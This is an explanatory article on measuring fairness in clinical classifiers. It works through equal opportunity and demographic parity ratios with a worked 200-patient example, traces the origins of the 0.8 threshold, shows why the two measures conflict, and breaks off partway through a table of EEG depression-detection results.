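# Equal opportunity and demographic parity in clinical classifiers, and what bias mitigation costs in F1

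## What is counted when a clinical classifier is checked for fairness?

A clinical classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient and gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the patient probably has, or will develop, a certain condition. Hospitals use classifiers to identify inpatients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or patients likely to return soon after discharge. These programs are now common. Using a 2025 national survey of US hospitals, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients.

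To check a classifier for fairness, an analyst groups patients by a trait such as sex, age or race and compares the classifier's results across the groups. Two common measures are the equal opportunity ratio, which compares the groups' detection rates, and the demographic parity ratio, which compares how often the classifier flags patients in each group, whether or not they have the condition. Developers who find a gap may try to narrow it, which is called debiasing, but this often lowers F1, a standard score of overall performance. All of these measures are calculated by counting patients in four categories, defined by whether they have the condition and whether the classifier flagged them.

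### From patient data to a yes or no

Developers train a classifier on data from past patients. Each patient has inputs, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and earlier diagnoses, and a label, which is 1 if the records show the condition and 0 if they don't. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a risk score between 0 and 1. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more complicated calculation, but it usually still produces a score.

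To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the program then flags every patient whose score is above it. A patient who scores 0.62 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more true cases but also raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The right setting therefore depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and often on how many patients the staff can follow up.

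Health systems used the scores of one American algorithm to choose patients for care management, a program of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a health system that applied two thresholds to the score. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked the primary care doctor to consider whether the program would help.

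### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

In an invented example of 200 patients, 120 are in group A and 80 are in group B. According to the labels, 48 patients in group A and 16 in group B have the condition. A classifier marks each patient as yes or no, which gives four possible combinations of prediction and label.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (a case, flagged) | 36 | 9 | 45 |
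| False negative (a case, missed) | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| False positive (no condition, flagged: a false alarm) | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| True negative (no condition, not flagged) | 60 | 57 | 117 |
| All patients | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Statisticians call a table of these four counts a confusion matrix. Rates are calculated by dividing these counts, and they differ mainly in which patients the denominator includes.

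Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition according to the labels, regardless of what the classifier predicts. It is 40% in group A (48 of 120) and 20% in group B (16 of 80). The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier flags, correctly or not. In group A, the classifier flags 36 people with the condition and 12 without it, so the selection rate is also 40% (48 of 120).

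The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. In group A, it flagged 36 of the 48 cases, or 75%. Clinicians call this rate sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall; *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis*, a review of cancer models, uses all three names. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags. In group A, it flagged 12 of these 72 people, or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The classifier flagged 48 patients in group A, and 36 of them had the condition, so its precision is 75%.

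| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | cases ÷ all patients | 48/120 = 40% | 16/80 = 20% | 64/200 = 32% |
| Selection rate | patients flagged ÷ all patients | 48/120 = 40% | 16/80 = 20% | 64/200 = 32% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ cases | 36/48 = 75% | 9/16 = 56% | 45/64 = 70% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ patients without the condition | 12/72 = 17% | 7/64 = 11% | 19/136 = 14% |
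| Precision | true positives ÷ patients flagged | 36/48 = 75% | 9/16 = 56% | 45/64 = 70% |
| F1 | 2 × true positives ÷ (cases + patients flagged) | 72/96 = 0.750 | 18/32 = 0.563 | 90/128 = 0.703 |

In this example, each group happens to have as many missed cases as false alarms (12 and 12 in one, 7 and 7 in the other), so the classifier flags exactly as many people as there are cases. Selection rate therefore equals prevalence, and precision equals the true positive rate. These quantities rarely match exactly in real classifiers.

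When few patients have a condition, a classifier can have a modest false positive rate even though most of its alerts are false. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an outside test on 38,455 hospitalizations, which found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%. The false positive rate was therefore 17%, but about 88% of the alerts were false. The first percentage is a share of hospitalizations without sepsis, and the second is a share of alerts. The published figures imply that about 65 of every 1,000 hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model flagged about 21 of those and about 159 of the other 935, so about 21 of roughly 180 alerts were right.

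F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of cases and the number of patients flagged. The harmonic mean is useful because either measure is easy to inflate on its own. A classifier that flagged all 200 patients would find every case, for a true positive rate of 100%, but its precision would be only 32%. The ordinary average of the two is 0.66, while the F1 is 0.485. For the sepsis model, the reported sensitivity and precision give an F1 of about 0.18.

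Why not simply use accuracy, the share of patients whom the classifier gets right? In the example it is 81% overall, 80% in group A and 82.5% in group B. By that measure group B comes out slightly *better* served, although the classifier misses nearly half of its cases. The reason is that group B has many people without the condition, and most of them are easy to get right. A program that never flagged anybody in group B would be 80% accurate there and of no use to its 16 cases. F1 leaves the true negatives out of the sum, so it gives no credit for them. (That has its own drawback: F1 alone can't tell anyone how many healthy patients the classifier correctly left alone.)

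### What one overall score leaves out

The classifier's overall F1 of 0.703 doesn't show that it detects 75% of the cases in group A but only 56% of those in group B. A second classifier, run on the same 200 patients, could find 34 of the 48 cases in group A and 11 of the 16 in group B, with the same total of 19 false alarms. Its detection rates would be almost equal, at 71% and 69%, and its F1 would also be 0.703.

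Overall F1 pools the counts from both groups, so each group's weight is its number of cases plus its number of flagged patients, which is 96 for group A and 32 for group B. Group A has 60% of the patients but three quarters of the weight, because the condition is twice as common there. A developer who tunes a classifier to raise overall F1 therefore has less to gain from fixing errors in group B.

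The gap is small when counted in patients. If the classifier had detected cases in group B at group A's rate, it would have found 12 of the 16 instead of 9. Gaps in real systems can be much wider. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the US health policy organization, cites a suicide-prediction model that detected 62% of suicides among White patients and 10% among Black patients. Those are true positive rates, and averaging them would misrepresent the model's performance in both groups.

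A sensitive attribute, sometimes called a protected attribute, is a characteristic that divides patients into groups. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it as information about a patient on which the algorithm should not discriminate when it predicts an outcome. Race and sex are familiar examples, but the paper also describes health disparities by many other attributes, including age, education, income, insurance and language. A single tool can perform worse for some groups on several of these attributes. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, performs differently by sex and by age. Dutch analyses found that it also underperforms for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

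A classifier that never receives a patient's race as an input can still have a racial gap in its results. Chen and colleagues call withholding the attribute from the classifier naive, because other inputs may be correlated with it. A postcode or an insurance type, for example, can carry a good deal of information about race. Withholding race from the analyst is worse, because the analyst then has no groups to compare and cannot find the gap.

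### How such gaps came to attention in medicine

The best-known case is the care-management algorithm with the two thresholds, which did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outside researchers seldom get: a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and training target, along with records of patients' health outcomes. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients and found that, at the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, where enrollment became automatic, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

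The developers wanted to predict who would need care, but they trained the algorithm to predict who would cost money. Need and cost differ if some people get less care than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year, so an algorithm that predicted costs correctly ranked them too low. This is label bias, an error in the labels that differs between groups. A check against costs would have shown almost no difference between races, because patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the racial disparity in scoring would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They compared the health of people with equal scores rather than measuring a gap in true positive rates, but both are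 ways of looking for the same kind of harm.

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, repeated the analysis on its own national data, about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Optum still called the study's conclusion "misleading" in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, arguing that the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide selection and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. That is a fair point about how the tool was supposed to work, but in the one health system studied, doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled there. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores,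 and 26.9% if it had picked those among them with the worst predicted health.

That was in 2019, but Obermeyer (2024), in written testimony to the US Senate titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He said the same mechanism affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. KFF reports that President Trump rescinded earlier orders on the equitable use of AI in health care in January 2025. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity. Runquist also notes that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

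Among US hospitals with predictive models in their record systems, the share that had evaluated most or all of those models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy checks were more common, at 62.6% and 70.7%. Those figures don't show which rates each hospital compared when it checked for bias, so two hospitals that both reported checking may have counted different things.

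## What do the equal opportunity ratio and the demographic parity ratio measure?

The demographic parity ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, and the equal opportunity ratio is one group's true positive rate divided by another's.

In symbols, let Ŷ be the classifier's answer (1 for a flag), Y the label (1 for a patient with the condition) and G the patient's group. Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) is then the share of group B that the classifier flags, with the vertical bar meaning "among patients for whom". With group A as the comparison, the two ratios are:

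- demographic parity ratio = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) ÷ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)
- equal opportunity ratio = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) ÷ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A)

The equal opportunity ratio uses the same formula as the demographic parity ratio but includes only patients who have the condition (Y = 1). In the example of 200 patients, the demographic parity ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50. The equal opportunity ratio is 0.5625 ÷ 0.75 = 0.75, because the classifier flags 9 of the 16 cases in group B and 36 of the 48 in group A. The classifier is therefore half as likely to flag a person in group B as a person in group A, but three quarters as likely if both have the condition.

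An analyst can calculate either ratio without knowing how the classifier works, which helps when a vendor keeps its formula secret. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and the groups. The demographic parity ratio doesn't use the outcome labels, so a hospital could calculate it before anyone knows which patients were ill. The equal opportunity ratio requires the labels, and any errors in them carry over into the ratio. If doctors had failed to diagnose some cases in group B, those patients would be counted as "without the condition", and 9 of 16 would be the wrong fraction.

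### Where the definitions came from

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the older idea. Hardt and colleagues list a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues among the early works that used it, and they credit a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues with showing its faults. One fault is that a classifier can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it flags the same percentage of each. Suppose a classifier kept its present answers for group A and flagged 32 people in group B at random. It would flag 40% of each group, for a perfect demographic parity ratio of 1, but catch only about 6 of group B's 16 cases. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when developers have little training data from one of the groups. The other fault is that demographic parity rules out even an error-free classifier if the condition is more common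 in one group.

Dwork and colleagues wanted similar individuals to get similar treatment, which requires a measure of how similar two people are. Hardt and colleagues thought such a measure would often be hard to find, and used the true outcome instead. Their main proposal, equalized odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. In their standard example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the definition places no requirement on people who would default. Similarly, the equal opportunity ratio for the 200 patients does not include the false positive rates, which are 17% in group A and 11% in group B.

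Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for checking classifiers, distinguishes two kinds of harm. An allocation harm concerns who gets something, such as a loan or a place in a program. A quality-of-service harm means a system works less well for some people than for others. According to Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, demographic parity addresses allocation harms, while equal opportunity can help diagnose both kinds.

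Hardt and colleagues wrote their definitions as equalities, which a classifier either satisfies or doesn't. Real classifiers almost never satisfy them exactly, so an analyst needs to measure how far off a classifier is. A ratio is one way to do this, but the analyst still has several choices to make.

### Choices that change the number

The same 200 patients produce all of the following figures.

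| Calculation | True positive rates | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Group B ÷ group A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Group A ÷ group B | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Smallest rate ÷ largest rate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Group B ÷ all 200 patients | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Group A minus group B | 19 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

One convention is to choose a reference group in advance and use its rate as the denominator. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) divides the protected group's rate by the non-protected group's. FairMLHealth, a toolkit with a tutorial on fairness in health care, divides the "unprivileged" group's rate by the "privileged" group's. Because this ratio can exceed 1, it shows which group has the lower rate.

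It can be hard to decide which group is privileged. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a paper on IBM's fairness toolkit, defines it as the group that has historically been at a systematic advantage. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 341 publications, defines it as the group that receives favourable treatment. These definitions can pick out different groups, since a classifier may well work better for a historically disadvantaged group. It also isn't obvious which age group has historically had the advantage in medicine.

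In Fairlearn, the demographic parity ratio is the smallest group's selection rate divided by the largest, however many groups there are, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The ratio doesn't show which group is worse served. A reported ratio of 0.50 by sex could mean that the classifier flags women half as often as men, or the reverse.

With more than two groups, the choice of reference group can determine whether a classifier meets the popular cut-off of 0.8. Suppose that a classifier detects 80% of cases in one group, 72% in another and 60% in a third. Dividing the smallest rate by the largest gives 0.75, which is below the cut-off. If the analyst instead uses the group at 72% as the reference because it is the biggest, the other two ratios are 1.11 and 0.83, and neither is below the cut-off. However, the smallest-over-largest ratio depends only on the two extreme groups, and in a dataset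 with many groups these are often tiny, so chance strongly affects their rates.

A third possibility is to compare each group with all patients together. In the running example, the true positive rate for all 200 patients is 45 of 64, or 70%, and group B's rate divided by that is exactly 0.80 instead of 0.75. The gap looks smaller, although the classifier has not improved, because the overall rate includes group B's own cases and is therefore closer to group B's rate.

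### Ratio or difference

The choice between a ratio and a difference also matters, because very different gaps can produce the same ratio. Suppose one classifier detects 2% of cases in one group and 4% in another, and a second classifier detects 45% and 90%. Both have an equal opportunity ratio of 0.50, but the gap is 2 percentage points for the first and 45 for the second. Among 1,000 people with the condition in each group, the first classifier finds 20 fewer cases in the worse-served group, and the second finds 450 fewer. The ratio also doesn't show that the first classifier is nearly useless for both groups.

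In the running example, the choice between a ratio and a difference also affects how the two measures compare. The gap in selection rates looks much worse than the gap in true positive rates when both are expressed as ratios (0.50 and 0.75), but the gaps are almost the same size when expressed as differences (20 and 19 points).

A ratio also changes if the analyst counts misses instead of detections, even though the two contain the same information. The classifier misses 25% of cases in group A and 44% in group B. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.57 for misses and 0.75 for detections, while the difference is 19 points either way. The classifier that detects 45% and 90% of cases has a detection ratio of 0.50, but its miss rates are 55% and 10%, so one group's miss rate is 5.5 times the other's.

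The difference can also mislead, so it isn't a better measure in general. If a classifier for a rare condition flags 0.4% of one group and 0.1% of another, the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, but the classifier flags people in the first group four times as often. It is more sensible to report both rates, because readers can then calculate the ratio and the difference.

Ratios are least reliable when a rate is near zero. If a classifier detects 1 of 50 cases in the reference group and 4 of 50 in the other group, the ratio is 4. With one more detection in the reference group, the ratio would be 2, and with none it would be undefined. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger keeps the ratio from exceeding 1, but the ratio is then 0 whenever the classifier flags nobody in one group, whether it flags 1% or 90% of the other.

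Some researchers add a small constant to both rates to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless when the rates are large. In the running example, adding 0.01 to each selection rate changes the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. But when the rates are tiny, the constant can determine the ratio. If a classifier flags 1 in 1,000 people in one group and nobody in the other, adding 0.01 to both rates gives a ratio of 0.91, which looks nearly fair, while adding 0.0001 gives 0.09. A paper that uses such a constant therefore needs to state its size.

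### What "positive" means in medicine

Lending and hiring shaped these definitions. Hardt and colleagues describe Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion. Bellamy and colleagues use the term "favorable label" for an outcome that gives the recipient an advantage, such as getting a loan or not being arrested. In that setting, a positive prediction benefits the person who receives it, so the group with the lower selection rate is the disadvantaged one.

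In diagnosis, a positive prediction, or flag, means that the patient probably has a condition such as sepsis, depression or a tumour. Whether the flag helps the patient depends on what the hospital does next. FairMLHealth's tutorial describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts which patients will have a long stay in intensive care. Although the long stay is bad, the flag is a scarce benefit because it brings early health and financial counselling funded by small donations. A flag that leads to a biopsy helps a patient who has cancer but puts a healthy patient through an unnecessary procedure.

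What a demographic parity ratio of 0.50 means in a clinic depends on what a flag leads to. Group B is flagged at half the rate of group A, so by this measure B is worse off if flagged patients get extra nursing, and A is worse off if they get an unpleasant test. The equal opportunity ratio is easier to interpret because it covers only people who have the condition, and for them a flag is usually how they get treated.

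The choice of favourable outcome can also change the ratios. AI Fairness 360 has users specify which value of the label is favourable, and Franks and Miroshnikov include the favourable outcome in their definitions of both measures. An analyst who considers health the favourable outcome might reasonably enter "no condition". The demographic parity calculation would then compare the patients whom the classifier *doesn't* flag, 60% of group A and 80% of group B. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.75 instead of 0.50, and group A now has the lower rate.

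The effect on equal opportunity is more serious. With "no condition" as the favourable outcome, the same formula compares the share of healthy patients whom the classifier correctly labels as healthy. This share is 83% in group A (60 of 72) and 89% in group B (57 of 64), which gives a ratio of 0.94. The analyst could follow the published definition exactly and report near-perfect equal opportunity without ever mentioning that the classifier misses 7 of group B's 16 cases.

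### One measure, several names

Different sources use different names for the same fairness measure, and AI Fairness 360 alone contains more than 71 measures for detecting bias. Bellamy and colleagues call the ratio of selection rates "disparate impact" and the difference between them "statistical parity difference". Franks and Miroshnikov call the ratio the "adverse impact ratio". Both names for the ratio mean the same as Fairlearn's "demographic parity ratio", apart from the choice of which group's selection rate is the denominator.

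AI Fairness 360 can also cause confusion because it can calculate disparate impact on a dataset's labels as well as on a classifier's predictions. The label version is a ratio of prevalences and involves no classifier. In the running example, both versions are 0.50 only because the selection rate happens to equal prevalence in each group.

Some tools report equal opportunity as a difference and others as a ratio. Bellamy and colleagues define an "equal opportunity difference", for which 0 means equal. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, the documentation of another toolkit, describes an equal opportunity ratio, for which 1 means equal. Some papers use both scales. The abstract of *Fair Patient Model* (Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang, 2023), a study of intensive-care records, reports improvements in an "equality of opportunity difference" and an "equalized odds ratio". Under the usual definitions,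 the difference improves as it gets closer to 0 and the ratio improves as it gets closer to 1.

The abbreviation EOR causes the most confusion because it can stand for either equal opportunity ratio or equalized odds ratio. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026), a study that detects depression from video of people's faces, uses it for the equalized odds ratio. This is the lower of two ratios, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates, each calculated by dividing the smaller rate by the larger. For the 200 patients, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.75 and the ratio of false positive rates is 0.66 (11% against 17%), so the EOR would be 0.66. A reader who took that for the equal opportunity ratio would conclude that the classifier detects cases in group B at 66% of group A's rate, when the true figure is 75%. The confusion is avoidable, since Fairlearn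 lists equalized odds and equal opportunity as separate functions.

FairMLHealth's reference table says equalized odds holds when the probability of a positive prediction is about the same in all groups. Taken literally, this describes demographic parity, because it leaves out the condition on the true outcome. The safest way to identify a metric is by its numerator and denominator, not its name.

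### Where the 0.8 cut-off comes from

Many papers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias, a threshold that comes from American hiring practice. A panel advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed an 80% test in 1971, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally see evidence of "adverse impact" if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Hardt and colleagues note that Feldman and colleagues brought the rule into machine learning in 2015 with a formal definition of disparate impact. This helps to explain the name in AI Fairness 360.

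The original guidelines qualify the 0.8 threshold in ways that people often ignore. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still defend a selection procedure by showing that it is a valid test for the job. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if it is based on small numbers. In the running example, one more detected case in group B would raise the equal opportunity ratio from 0.75 to 0.83. The guidelines also state that they don't apply to employers' duties under age discrimination law, though clinical papers routinely apply 0.8 to age groups.

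The EEOC's rule is about selection rates in hiring, so it concerns demographic parity. Applying it to true positive rates is an analogy that the EEOC's text does not support.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review, writing before any final rule had appeared, reported that the commission's agenda projected one in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Researchers can keep using 0.8 as a convention either way, but it would be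 odd to cite it as a legal standard without mentioning that the guidelines may be rescinded.

Analysts who use a reference group also need an upper limit, since their ratios can exceed 1. A common choice is to accept anything from 0.80 to 1.20, but these limits don't match. If one group's rate is 0.8 times another's, the other's is 1.25 times the first, so the upper limit that matches 0.80 is 1.25. With selection rates of 50% and 61%, dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.82, which passes, but dividing the higher by the lower gives 1.22, which fails. Taking logarithms removes the problem, because the logarithms of 0.8 and 1.25 are the same distance from zero. Franks and Miroshnikov mention the negative logarithm of the ratio as one possible measure of bias.

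The hiring guidelines don't justify using 0.8 as a threshold in health care. A medical justification would have to start from what happens to patients. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of cases in one group and 77% in another. The ratio is 0.81, so it passes, although it misses 5% of cases in the first group and 23% in the second. A classifier that detects 5% and 3% of cases has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, with a gap of only 2 points. If the condition kills people when doctors miss it, the 18-point gap is plainly worse.

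The hiring rule gives even less support for the word "severe", because it has a single cut-off and no grades below it. An author who calls a ratio of 0.75 moderate and one of 0.50 severe is using a scale from another source, and should name that source and state how many missed cases or false alarms each grade represents.

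## Why can a model pass one of the two measures and fail the other?

Unlike the equal opportunity ratio, the demographic parity ratio includes healthy patients as well as ill ones, so it depends on what share of each group is ill. A short equation describes this dependence, which explains most disagreements between the two measures.

### The equation behind the selection rate

A classifier flags some of the people who have the condition (at the true positive rate) and some of those who don't (at the false positive rate). Weighting each rate by the share of the group it applies to gives:

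selection rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Among the 200 patients, the share flagged is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.167 = 0.40 in group A and 0.20 × 0.5625 + 0.80 × 0.109 = 0.20 in group B. The equation holds for any classifier because it only adds the correct flags to the false ones.

Suppose a perfect classifier flags all 48 cases in group A, all 16 in group B and nobody else. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so its equal opportunity ratio is 1. Its selection rates equal the prevalences, 40% and 20%, so its demographic parity ratio is 0.50. It fails the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.80, even though all its predictions are correct.

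Differences in prevalence are common in medicine. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested classifiers that look for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In their data, 28.5% of patients aged 40 or under had the condition, compared with 45.6% of those over 60. An error-free classifier would therefore have a demographic parity ratio of 0.625 between the youngest and oldest groups. Franco and colleagues regard the age difference as real, because the heart problems, kidney problems and cancers that cause effusions are more common in older people.

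The flawed classifier in the running example also has a demographic parity ratio of 0.50, the same as the perfect one. To see why, note that the number of flags equals the number of true positives divided by precision. It follows that:

demographic parity ratio = prevalence ratio × equal opportunity ratio ÷ precision ratio

The demographic parity ratio of group B to group A is the ratio of their prevalences times the ratio of their recalls, divided by the ratio of their precisions, or 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ 0.75 = 0.50. Missed cases lower group B's selection rate, but false alarms raise it by the same proportion, so neither problem is visible in the demographic parity ratio.

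Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, divide the gap between two groups' selection rates into parts due to differences in true positive rate, false positive rate and prevalence. By their formula, 7.5 of the 20 percentage points separating the groups among the 200 patients are due to group B's lower true positive rate, 3.4 to its lower false positive rate and 9.1 to its lower prevalence. The 9.1 points would remain if the classifier had group B's true and false positive rates for both groups. If it had group A's rates for both, 11.7 points would remain, so the split depends on which group's rates the analyst takes as the standard.

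A model can also pass demographic parity and fail equal opportunity, and Rivas and Frank prove that there is no limit to how badly it can fail. For example, if half the people in each of two groups are ill, a classifier could flag only the ill people in the first group and only the healthy people in the second. It would flag 50% of each group, so the demographic parity ratio would be 1, but the equal opportunity ratio would be 0 because it would flag none of the ill people in the second group.

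### Which requirements can hold together

Equalized odds requires the groups to share both a true positive rate, *t*, and a false positive rate, *f*. If the prevalences are *p* in group A and *q* in group B, the equation gives selection rates of *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* and *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

difference in selection rates = (*p* − *q*) × (*t* − *f*)

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the prevalences are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the classifier flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes it useless for diagnosis.

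Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this result and illustrate it with a bank that screens mortgage applicants. In one group 33% of applicants would repay on time, and in the other 10% would. If the bank selects 70% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, it selects 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. If it selects 30% of applicants in both groups regardless of whether they would repay, it satisfies both requirements, but its selection is no better than chance.

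A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, whenever prevalence differs between the groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that no classifier with equal selection rates can then have a small error in both groups. Among the 200 patients, for example, if a classifier flags 40% of group B, where only 20% are ill, at least 20% of the group must be false alarms. Whatever selection rate the groups share, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

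Equal opportunity, by contrast, can hold together with demographic parity if the false positive rates differ. Suppose that group A's results stay as they are, with a true positive rate of 75% and a selection rate of 40%. Group B needs the same two rates, so the classifier must find 12 of its 16 cases and flag 32 of its 80 patients. The equation becomes:

0.40 = 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × false positive rate

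The solution is a false positive rate of 0.3125 in group B, or 20 false alarms among its 64 people without the condition. Both ratios are now 1. However, people without the condition are nearly twice as likely to get a false alarm in group B as in group A (31% against 17%), and only 12 of group B's 32 flags are correct, compared with 36 of 48 in group A. Overall F1 drops from 0.703 to 0.667, although the classifier finds three more cases than before.

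If the developer instead cut group A's selection rate to 20%, the model could flag only 24 people in that group, which has 48 cases. The true positive rate in group A could then be no higher than 50%, and equal opportunity would require the same rate in group B.

Choosing a separate threshold for each group may not achieve both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues consider a classifier whose scores separate positives from negatives equally well in two groups with different prevalence. Thresholds that equalise its selection rates leave both the true and false positive rates unequal. If the thresholds equalise the true positive rates instead, they also equalise the false positive rates, and the selection rates then differ. To satisfy both measures, the classifier has to be worse at telling ill from healthy patients in the group with the lower prevalence.

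Equal opportunity alone does not limit false positives. *Coping with Mistreatment in Fair Algorithms* (Kulshrestha and Safro, 2021) found that training a classifier for equal opportunity raised false positive rates across groups in a criminal-justice dataset and a drug-use dataset. The results were less clear for 452 heart-rhythm records, where the gap in false positive rates between the sexes grew from 16 to 21 percentage points, but with standard deviations of more than 10 points.

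### Depression detection from brain recordings

Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025) give an example of the two measures disagreeing in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection Using EEG Data*. They trained neural networks to detect depression from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used three existing datasets and compared the results for men and women. They divided the rate for the sex with fewer participants by the rate for the other, so the ratio is women ÷ men in the Mumtaz and MODMA datasets and men ÷ women in Rest. They counted ratios from 0.80 to 1.20 as fair.

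| Dataset | Depressed men | Depressed women | Prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz (58 people) | 17 of 37 (46%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 1.35 |
| MODMA (53 people) | 13 of 33 (39%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1.40 |
| Rest (121 people) | 12 of 47 (26%) | 34 of 74 (46%) | 0.56 |

All three prevalence ratios are outside the accepted range. A network that diagnosed everyone correctly would therefore fail demographic parity on every dataset.

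The study used three networks. Deep-Asymmetry compares signal strength between pairs of electrodes, GTSAN works from features of one-second segments, and 1DCNN-LSTM combines two standard designs for time-series data. Kwok and colleagues report no GTSAN results for Rest.

They also tried five debiasing methods. Data augmentation adds artificial recordings, massaging changes some training labels, and reweighing gives some training examples more weight. Regularisation penalises gaps in error rates during training, and reject option classification changes some uncertain predictions after training. Each cell below gives the demographic parity ratio, the equal opportunity ratio and F1, in that order.

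| Dataset and network | No debiasing | Augmentation | Massaging | Reweighing | Regularisation | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz, Deep-Asymmetry | 1.32 / 1.00 / 0.985 | 1.33 / 1.00 / 0.986 | 1.29 / 0.98 / 0.971 | 1.31 / 0.99 / 0.978 | 1.31 / 0.99 / 0.978 | 1.33 / 1.00 / 0.986 |
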